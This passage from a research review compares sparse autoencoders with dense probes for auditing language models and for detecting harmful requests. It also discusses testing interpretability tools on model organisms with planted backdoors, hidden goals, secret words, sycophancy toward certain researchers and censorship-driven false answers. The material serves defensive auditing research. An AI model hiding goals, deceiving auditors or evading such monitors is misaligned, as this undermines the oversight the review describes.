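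The audits also differed in which model the SAE was trained on. Anthropic trained its SAE on a snapshot of the model under audit and checked that it still worked on other snapshots. AuditBench used a public SAE made for the original Llama model, with labels written in advance, so it may have had no latent for a behaviour that fine-tuning added. OpenAI's SAE also predated the fine-tuning, but it had a suitable latent because emergent misalignment apparently strengthened a character that GPT-4o already represented.

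The largest difference is probably what the researchers were trying to learn, since SAEs can be good at explaining a known behaviour but poor at finding an unknown one. OpenAI knew that its models were misaligned and wanted to know why. Anthropic already suspected that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, and used the latents to measure how much this mattered. In AuditBench, the agent had to work out the behaviour without knowing in advance what it was.

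A release audit has no known answer to check against, so it can't show what it missed. Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed most in Sonnet 4.5, but cautioned that this doesn't rule deception out. In AuditBench, some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally, and none of the white-box tools helped the auditing agent discover this. An audit like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could easily miss similar behavior in a released model.

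Some targets in AuditBench's first round of models also had a flaw that nobody had planted. They continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model read 11,060 investigation transcripts, and traced it to mislabelled examples in the KTO data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. This was the closest the benchmark came to a release audit, in which auditors look for accidental problems without knowing what they are, and reading the outputs was enough to find the flaw.

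On current evidence, auditors should use black-box methods to look for unknown problems and SAEs to investigate any resulting suspicions. SAEs would get a fairer test as a search tool if researchers ranked the latents in AuditBench's models by how much they changed from the original Llama and let a stronger agent steer with them.

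## SAE latents as classifiers, compared with dense probes

SAE latents can also be used to detect something researchers already know how to describe, such as a request for help with a crime. This use is easier to judge than the open-ended search in AuditBench because it has an obvious baseline, the dense probe. A dense probe is a linear probe on the full activation vector, and fitting one takes labelled examples but no trained dictionary.

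### Why a few latents might do better

A dense probe has one weight for every number in the activation vector, often thousands. With few training examples, many settings of those weights fit the data equally well, and some rely on coincidences in the data. If all the harmful prompts in a training set are commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, the probe can learn this spurious correlation and treat a question mark as evidence that a prompt is harmless.

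The hypothesis behind SAE classifiers is that a concept such as harmful intent corresponds to a small number of latents. A classifier that uses only those latents has few weights to learn, so it should need less training data than a dense probe and have less opportunity to rely on chance correlations in that data. People can also read the latents' labels and remove latents that look irrelevant.

The standard way to build such a classifier is k-sparse probing, where k is the number of latents it may use:

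1. Run the labelled training examples through the model and the SAE.
2. For each latent, take its average strength on positive examples minus its average strength on negative ones, and ignore the sign.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit logistic regression to those latents alone.

This works badly if the concept is spread over many latents, or if the SAE loses part of it in reconstruction. Suppose, in an invented example, that activations have three numbers, which respond to weapons, fraud and stalking. The SAE has latents for the first two but none for stalking, which was rare in its training text. Ten harmful prompts and some harmless ones give these values:

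| Prompts | Activations | Weapons latent | Fraud latent | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five about weapons | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Three about fraud | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Two about stalking | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmless | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The difference in averages is 1.0 for the weapons latent and 0.6 for the fraud latent, so with k = 1 the classifier uses only the weapons latent. It catches five of the ten harmful prompts, and its AUROC is 0.75. With k = 2 it catches eight, and the AUROC is 0.90. A larger k would not help, because the SAE gives stalking prompts and harmless prompts the same values. A dense probe that sums the three activations catches all ten.

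### Harmful requests under unseen jailbreaks

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the hypothesis on Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect prompts in which the user wanted something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguised the request. The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with two jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also added instructions that made alarming text harmless, such as a request to count its words, so that a classifier could not succeed just by spotting alarming words.

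The dense probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new prompts, while the best single latent did worse. With five or more latents, the sparse classifiers nearly matched the dense probe on familiar prompts but generalised less well to new ones, although the team had expected them to generalise better.

The SAE classifiers did worse than the dense probe partly because the SAE's training data contained no chat replies from the model. Fine-tuning the SAE on such replies improved the classifiers but did not close the gap. A dense probe also did slightly worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations, which indicates that the SAE lost some of the relevant information. The team could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE had failed to learn it.

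The SAE did improve the experiment by helping the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two training datasets responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed such differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the dense probe too, since it could otherwise have learned to rely on them.

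After the project, the team made SAE research a lower priority and moved towards model diffing, model organisms and models that reason in writing. Besides the classifier results, which would not have caused this shift on their own, the team cited known defects in the latents and other groups' failures to beat baselines when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. They still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour.

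Marks objected that the test reveals little about SAEs. Even with a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts, sparse classifiers might not do better on new data, because that depends on whether rules built from a few concepts generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents to keep or exclude. Another commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmarks' definition. A latent for the model's concept would then describe the model well but score badly on the benchmarks. A better test of that latent would be how well it predicts whether the model will refuse.

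These objections matter to anyone who wants to know whether latents match a model's real concepts, but they are little help to someone who needs to detect harmful requests, because the dense probe still works better.

### Stronger baselines on 113 datasets

One task could have been a bad choice for SAEs, so a much broader comparison helps. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. Two of the DeepMind researchers co-authored this paper, so the studies are not fully independent.

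The researchers imitated a practitioner choosing among several methods. Five used dense activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE classifiers as an extra option. Picking the best of many SAE classifiers by test score would have favoured SAEs by luck.

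With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions where they expected interpretable latents to help. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two labels as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight datasets with altered test prompts, plain logistic regression generalised better overall.

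A latent can detect a narrower concept than its label suggests. For example, a latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English prompts but only 0.64 on French translations of those prompts. It did not activate on the French phrase.

The study also ran a test close to the one Marks wanted. For three of the altered datasets, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, while all eight seemed necessary on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in prompts, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem.

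SAEs looked better at first when the classifiers could use the whole prompt. The tests so far had used only activations at the last token. If the classifier instead took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the dense competitors still used only the last token. The researchers therefore added a dense probe with attention pooling, which learns one direction, q, for deciding which tokens matter and another, v, for scoring them:

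score = a₁(v · h₁) + a₂(v · h₂) + …, where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / (exp(q · h₁) + exp(q · h₂) + …)

Here hₜ is the activation vector at token t, and the weights aₜ sum to 1. With this probe as an option, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The comparison used at most 60 datasets, so the number of wins fell from roughly a dozen to five. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts this result as evidence that baselines matter, but warns against using pooling to explain every positive result in other studies. Studies also differ in which latents they select and which classifiers they use.

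SAEs might still outperform dense probes if their latents matched the true features, but nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed that uncertainty by generating artificial activations from known features. On the 4,096 most common features, dense probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The SAE's lower score is unsurprising because it learned its latents without labels, but the gap shows that current SAEs miss a good deal even when the features exist.

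### Deception data and random dictionaries

More recent tests have not improved the case for sparse classifiers. In July 2026, Moustafa, Feser and Mai, in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), compared dense activations with SAE latents for detecting lies by Gemma 2 27B. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested it on four of the datasets in Liars' Bench. They also trained probes on half of each test dataset and tested them on the other half. For these probes, they added a question about whether the model's last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No" themselves and recorded the resulting activations. These are the AUROCs:

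| Lies about | Dense, other training data | SAE, other training data | Dense, same dataset | SAE, same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself, in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether the model has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

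Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the two representations perform similarly. The first pair of columns provides little support for this, because neither classifier works on three of the four datasets. The second pair shows that the latents contain nearly as much usable information about lying as the dense activations do when the training data suit the task. But using latents does not make the classifier more accurate, and it still fails on new kinds of lies, as dense probes do.

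Even a good score for a sparse classifier is weak evidence that its latents are meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed at its random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, each SAE had 73,728 latents. The researchers then tested how well the single best latent could recognise concepts such as professions, sentiment or programming languages. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In one comparison the results were:

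| SAE | Accuracy of the best single latent |
| --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 70% |
| Random directions for the latents, trained encoder | 70% |
| Random encoder, apart from its thresholds | 65% |

The likely reason is the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and k-sparse probing selects those.

The paper's headline comparison uses a weaker restriction, in which each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. However, a direction under this restriction is far from random. It can be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Fully random directions are a stricter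 check, and training did make a difference there on other measures. One kind of SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations when fully trained but only 58% with random directions.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Their test on artificial data is more troubling for auditors. When some of the 3,200 true features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE might therefore miss a hidden goal that rarely affects a model's behaviour.

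### Where SAE latents have done well

In the best-known positive result, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024). With max-pooling, latents did about as well as dense activations or slightly better on prompts written by a model, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. On prompts that the researchers had translated or encoded in unusual formats, the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for dense activations.

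This seems to conflict with the "living room" latent that failed in French. But Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did not limit their classifier to a few latents, and they had trained the SAE on a lot of additional biology text. An SAE prepared for the task may well generalise better than a public one. The dense probe they compared it with was also weak, because it max-pooled each activation dimension separately, which Kantamneni and colleagues later found to work poorly. Bricken and colleagues called their work preliminary and recommended dense activations where accuracy matters most.

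Latents have also helped defend models against jailbreaks, when used for steering rather than classification. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, ran the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak around them. They looked for latents whose activity on the request itself changed consistently, then shifted those latents back while the model wrote its answer. On all four models tested, this balanced safety and usefulness better than the equivalent method on dense activations, especially against kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

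Assogba and colleagues' steering method avoids a weakness of SAE classifiers by adding whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct back to the activations, so the model loses no information. For fixed settings, the intervention is equivalent to adding one precomputed vector, so the finished defence does not need to run the SAE. The SAE's role is to help researchers choose a direction that affects less of the model's other behaviour.

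Detection without labelled harmful examples is another promising use. In September 2026, Chen, Kur and colleagues, in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), built detectors that learn only what safe text looks like. The simpler version works as follows:

1. Record the SAE latents for many safe examples.
2. Group examples with similar latents into clusters.
3. Keep only the latents that are active most often.
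4. Score a new example by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, using only those latents.

A second version learns which latents to use in each cluster. The table averages the results for five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The Gaussian mixture, a standard method that needs no SAE, models safe activations as a set of bell-shaped clusters.

| Detector | Uses harmful examples | AUROC | Harmful cases caught at 5% false alarms |
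| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, learned selection of latents | No | 0.909 | 62% |
| SAE, most frequent latents | No | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture on dense activations | No | 0.903 | 61% |
| Dense linear probe | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |

The SAE detectors don't need harmful examples, but neither does the Gaussian mixture, which performs almost as well. All of these methods perform much worse than a supervised probe, especially at a realistic threshold.

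The SAE detectors did better once they had a few labels. When the test included two new kinds of harmless text, the simpler version's AUROC was only 0.27 to 0.75, depending on the model, because it flagged the unfamiliar text as dangerous. Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. After this adjustment, the version with learned selection reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.990 and beat the supervised probe by 0.006 to 0.023 on all six models tested. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE detector, because the adjustment used examples of the new harmless text, but it is still good evidence that latents can be useful when labels are scarce.

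### Discovering concepts or detecting them

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that most of the negative results concern classification and steering, where researchers choose the concept beforehand. SAEs could be poor at these tasks and still be powerful for discovery, where the concept is the output.

The first half of this argument fits the evidence well. If labelled examples exist, a dense probe can be trained directly on them, while an SAE classifier depends on training without labels having produced suitable latents. The second half also needs to be tested against baselines, and results so far are mixed.

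Kantamneni and colleagues checked two discoveries of their own, both flaws in datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the best latents responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI text usually ended in a full stop and the human text often ended in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for bad grammar often conflicted with the official labels, many of which were wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

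Both discoveries were also possible with an ordinary dense probe. On 2.8 million tokens of general text, the human-or-AI probe responded most strongly to punctuation. The grammar probe disagreed with the labels on many of the same mislabelled sentences. The latent's one advantage was that it was more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because it had not been trained on the wrong labels.

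The weapons classifiers give a better reason to use latents. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one important latent responded to instructions about academic formatting and made the classifier more likely to rate a prompt harmless. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the dense one rated almost all of them harmless. Searching the dense classifier's largest weights for a similar weakness produced far less effective additions. But each of those weights applies to a single activation value, which is hard to interpret, so running the complete dense probe over a large body of text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, would have been a stronger baseline.

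An SAE still has one advantage over a dense probe, which is that it can list several cues separately, along with how much each one matters. A dense probe combines everything it has learned into one score, so the texts that activate it most may all reflect its strongest cue. Separate cues would help most when a dataset or model has several problems at once. However, semantic search matched the SAE on its main discovery in the auditing game, and SAEs gave little benefit in AuditBench. The distinction between discovery and detection is a good reason not to use SAEs as routine detectors, but it does not show that they are the best tool for discovery.

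### Dense probes in a production filter

Dense probes are now used at large scale. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. An earlier version used separate language models to check prompts and replies. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its replacement, which begins with a linear probe. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author, also led the 2023 paper on SAEs.

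The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude as it writes, and sends suspicious conversations to a fine-tuned language model. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model's score

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it does not refuse anything by itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of conversations on for further checking, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an intermediate version that checked everything with a language model. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computation. People paid to attack the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

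On about 7,000 earlier attempts to break the filters, the probe used as a low-compute first check did almost as well by itself as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Their errors also overlapped less than those of two language-model classifiers, so combining a probe with a language-model classifier worked especially well.

Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. The start of a harmful conversation may be harmless, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring it that way. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, then weight the error at each position by the exponential of its average score. If three positions have average scores of −4, 0 and 4, the last receives 98% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless start a low score with almost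 no penalty, but it is penalised heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

The transfer was easier than for lies or hidden goals because Anthropic could produce as many labels as it needed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) generate large amounts of training text from a written list of the kinds of content the filter should block or allow. When attackers find a gap, developers can revise the list and generate new examples. Whether a conversation contains instructions for a weapon can be judged from the text, while labeling a lie also requires knowing what the model believes.

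There is also much less reason to prefer SAEs when labels are plentiful. The probe needed only about a quarter of the available conversations, and more data did not improve it, so a method that learns from fewer examples would have helped little. An auditor looking for a hidden goal does not have plentiful labeled examples, and the main way to get them is to plant the goal in a model.

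## Circularity in testing tools on fine-tuned model organisms

Researchers first graded tools by planting known flaws in image classifiers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this method as a general test for interpretability tools in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. As in AuditBench, researchers who plant the flaws themselves can count how many a tool misses.

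The team planted 12 trojans (backdoors) in a ResNet-50. Four responded to a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four responded to a texture applied to the whole image. The last four responded to ordinary objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which was meant to make the network answer "cicada". The pasted pictures and textures worked on 82–100% of test images, and the ordinary objects on 31–43%.

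Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that generate or select images to push the classifier towards a chosen label. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool raised their accuracy above 50%, and none worked on the textures. Another 16 tools, which produce saliency maps, had an easier task because the images already contained the trigger. Most barely beat a simple edge detector, if at all.

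Casper and colleagues also warned that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. This warning applies to nearly every experiment on model organisms since.

### The circularity argument

The warning can be turned into an argument with three premises:

1. Researchers judge a tool by whether it finds a behaviour that they planted.
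2. Planting leaves marks in the model that natural training may not leave.
3. The tool may detect the marks instead of the behaviour.

If all three hold, a success is only weak evidence that the tool would find a goal that nobody planted. The test is circular because the same procedure creates both the known answer and the signal that reveals it.

The first premise describes common practice. The second is an empirical claim about training that researchers can check by comparing models. They have to test the third separately for each tool. It may hold for the defection probe, since the probe's near-perfect score could come from an unusually large shift that backdoor training produced in the activations.

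Some invented numbers show how little a success can prove. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its new tool can detect hidden goals in general. If it can, it will pass a test on a model organism 90% of the time. If it can't, the marks will still let it pass 80% of the time. After a pass,

chance that the tool detects goals = 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%

The successful experiment should raise the team's confidence in the tool by only three percentage points. If the organism had no marks, and a useless tool passed only 5% of the time, the same success would raise the chance that the tool works from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.035), or about 89%.

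Repeating the test on ten more organisms made by the same recipe wouldn't help much, because marks left by that recipe could explain every success. The team needs to know how often a useless tool would pass. The best way to find out is to compare organisms that behave alike but were built differently.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

In *narrow finetuning is different* (2025), Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum describe how they ran into the second premise by accident. To build targets for audits, Slocum trained models on documents that asserted false facts, but the models kept mentioning those facts in conversations barely related to them. When two other researchers decoded the intermediate activations into words, the false facts showed up before anyone had asked about them, so the targets were too easy to be useful.

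Cloud and Slocum suggest that narrow training makes its subject too salient in the model's representations. They also suspect that what a model learns this way is more fragile, and point out that the training data don't constrain most of the model's other behaviour.

The two researchers who did the decoding, Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, turned it into a systematic study with several others, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method needs the model before and after fine-tuning but none of the fine-tuning data:

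1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate each average difference into words, by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the vector represents.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.

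One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

The study covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents, six had learned narrow bad advice that made them broadly misaligned, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An AI agent tried to work out what each had been trained on. With the activation differences and five questions to the models, it identified the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent without the differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent still identified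 it for 82% when it couldn't ask any questions.

"Broad objective" is a fairly lenient standard. For the false-fact models, the agent could pass by naming the topic, such as baking cakes, even if it found no false claims. A model trained on correct advice about cakes would probably have produced much the same result. The agent reached one of the top two grades, which required more specific details, for only 30% of the organisms, compared with just 1% for the agent without the differences.

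Minder and colleagues explain the marks as overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two models and got slightly worse in the third, a small Gemma, but replacing activations along unrelated directions in that model worsened them by a similar amount.

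These results are strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces, but the evidence that ordinary training doesn't is weaker. Minder and colleagues applied the same method to models that had gone through broad chat training and found little or no trace of it. The argument predicts this, but chat training also covers so many subjects that there is no single topic to detect. Training on a moderately narrow domain left weaker traces that were still partly readable. If a model picked up a bad goal from a narrow part of its reinforcement learning, the traces could fall anywhere in this range.

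### The same behaviour from different recipes

Minder and colleagues designed their method to find marks, so its success doesn't show whether other tools rely on them. In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues came closer to an answer by running white-box tools on their 61 organisms, whose quirks concern Italian food, submarines and cakes. The organisms in Sheshadri and colleagues' recipe comparison could also have differed in how often they showed the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues had matched these rates, so the recipe should have made little difference to a tool that detected only the strength of the behaviour.

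They also made 96 distilled organisms. For each one, they collected ordinary replies from a model that already had the quirk and trained a clean model of a different make on them. They used different makes because a model can pick up a preference from apparently unrelated data generated by a closely related model, which is how the cat-loving model was made.

The table shows how often activation oracles led an investigator to the right quirk:

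| Organisms | Oracle success |
| --- | --- |
| Trained directly, average | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, with the quirk built into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Distilled, average | 16.3% |
| Distilled from models trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained on preferences | 5.6% |

A team would have reported that oracles work if it used an easy recipe, and that they fail if it distilled its organisms from preference-trained models. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk where the researchers tried it, so most of the variation isn't random noise. However, that quirk, cake baking, was hard for the tools to detect under most recipes, which left less room for variation.

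Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a distilled model is harder to read because it never saw the unnatural training text. It learned the quirk from replies written in another model's normal style. This fits the circularity argument well, but two models that recommend risotto equally often can also compute the recommendation in different ways, one of which is easier for an oracle to describe. If that happened here, the marks left by the unnatural text would explain only part of the difference in how readable the models are.

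The oracle read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A model that favours Italian food only when asked about dinner doesn't need to represent Italian food while answering a question about tax. Success on such prompts therefore suggests that training has made the model represent the quirk's subject even when it is irrelevant. For the same reason, the 16.3% may understate how well an oracle would do on prompts related to the quirk.

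Most of the best scores also depended on comparing the organism with the model it came from, and an auditor may not have a suitable earlier model. For the Italian food organisms, the oracle's success varied greatly between training recipes when it received the difference between the two models' activations, but stayed roughly constant when it received the fine-tuned model's activations alone. SAEs gave so little usable signal on these organisms that the researchers left them out of the main results.

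These results all come from three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters. Larger models could respond differently to the same recipes, and a behaviour such as deception might leave different traces. The study is still the best evidence for the third premise, because it finds large differences between recipes when the rate of misbehaviour is held nearly constant.

### Organisms that are damaged

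Fine-tuning may make planted behaviours too easy to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026) that it can also damage the model in ways that make the behaviours harder to find.

They propose that researchers check three things about an organism. It should show the planted behaviour only when the trigger is present. It should keep the original model's abilities, which they measure with a general-knowledge exam and a test of chat quality. Its reasoning and activations should look natural. To check the reasoning, they ask a language model to tell the organism's written reasoning from the original model's, and the ideal accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. To check the activations, they use the method of Minder and colleagues and count how many of the decoded words relate to the planted behaviour.

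By their count, most earlier studies of model organisms reported the behaviour and few or none of the other measures. Leaving those measures out can hide large differences between organisms. Two of the cake-baking organisms from the July study showed their quirk at the same rate, 71%, but one repeated itself when asked an ordinary question.

Wang and colleagues reran some of the July tests on 19 of the organisms and compared the results with these checks. Surprisingly, the logit lens tended to give more probability to quirk-related words in organisms that had better kept their general knowledge. The rank correlation was 0.76 for general knowledge, 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for natural reasoning, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

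This fits poorly with a simple version of the circularity argument. If planted behaviours are readable only because fine-tuning distorts the model, they should be hardest to read in the least distorted organisms.

However, the result held only when the lens read the organism's own activations. When it read the difference between those activations and the original model's, the correlations with knowledge and chat quality fell to 0.16 and 0.01. Activation oracles showed no reliable relationship either way. A single training choice also accounts for most of the pattern. Organisms trained on preferences kept more of their abilities than those fine-tuned on examples, and scored higher with the lens in 96% of pairings. Something else about preference training could explain both differences.

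The effect was also tiny in absolute terms. For the submarine quirk, the relevant words had a total probability of 0.087% in the best organism and 0.016% in the worst. The most common of those words at one layer was "/sub", which could just as easily be part of a web address as a reference to submarines.

A second set of organisms gives better evidence that damage matters. These models follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car. The released versions had lost much of their ability to explain themselves, and some gave no reason when asked for one. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with preference training. The hidden rules tended to become easier to extract with the logit lens in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

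In one case, the rule depended mainly on the brand and the price. Given the lens's output from the original organism, an AI agent usually recovered a rule about price alone, which predicted 56% of new answers. After retraining, "BMW" appeared near the top of the lens's output when the brand decided the answer. The agent then usually recovered a rule with both factors, which predicted 74–77% of new answers. The agent saw the same answers both times, so the difference came from the lens.

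The team's own organisms suggest that a model close to the original can be easier or harder to read, depending on the tool and the behaviour. The team trained Llama models to give biased medical answers, such as diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis regardless of the evidence, and examined them with the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens. Among models biased by race, the lens revealed more words related to the bias in those with better medical knowledge, but among models biased by gender, it revealed fewer in those with better chat quality.

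Other work suggests that damage is common. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from June 2026 based on a few weeks of exploratory tests, calls for more natural organisms. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that many released organisms followed instructions less well than their original models and had less consistent preferences. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that fine-tuned organisms often contradicted themselves when sampled repeatedly, including on questions about AI safety and their own nature, while frontier models rarely did. An organism that gives incompatible answers about itself is a poor stand-in for a model with a stable hidden goal, whatever a tool finds inside it.

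### Attempts to build better organisms

The most popular remedy is to mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning, so that constantly representing one subject no longer improves the model's predictions. Minder and colleagues mixed a fixed set of 40,000 documents about false facts with as many as 80,000 samples of web text. Adding just 4,000 samples considerably weakened the traces of fine-tuning. With equal amounts of both, none of their agents averaged a grade above 2 out of 5.

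Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts but found no such consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk much harder to find in two, made it much easier in two, and made no difference in four. The cake-baking organisms trained on documents had the clearest marks. In these, Wang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the decoded words still related to baking after mixing, slightly more than without it.

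The results may conflict partly because the studies held different things constant. In the experiments by Minder and colleagues, mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most of all in a small Llama model, where the marks disappeared fastest. Some of the reduction in marks may therefore have come from this weaker belief. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the quirk appeared equally often with and without mixing, which could have restored some of the marks. The studies also used different models and tools, and no experiment has isolated the cause.

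Mixing can also leave marks. When Wang and colleagues added general chat data to their medical organisms, the models' reasoning became easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons, partly because of formatting. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model. These organisms had almost no readable marks in their activations before mixing, so there was little for it to remove. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Measuring the marks first would be more sensible than following either rule.

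Preference training has better support, since it preserved medical accuracy better than fine-tuning on examples did for all three medical biases. Building the quirk into the original preference data is probably the most realistic recipe, but it requires access to that data, and the July study changed only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

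Distillation from a preference-trained model gives similarly hard targets for far less computing. Wang and colleagues suggest another cheap step, which is to move the organism's weights part of the way back towards the original model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

The organism is unchanged at q = 1 and loses the planted behaviour at q = 0. In an organism that recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. As q fell, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. This works because behaviour doesn't fall in proportion to the weights, but that may not be true of every behaviour.

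None of these remedies proves that an organism is realistic. Distilled organisms are harder for current tools to read, but that doesn't show that they resemble a model that developed its goal naturally. If researchers chose recipes because their tools failed on them, they would replace a test that is too easy with one that could be too hard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their proposed checks, which is that researchers could train an organism to score well on all of them without making it more realistic.

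### Censored models as natural test cases

A more direct way to avoid this circularity is to test tools on a model that conceals things for reasons unrelated to the test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese language models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. These models often give false answers or refuse to answer when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the knowledge.

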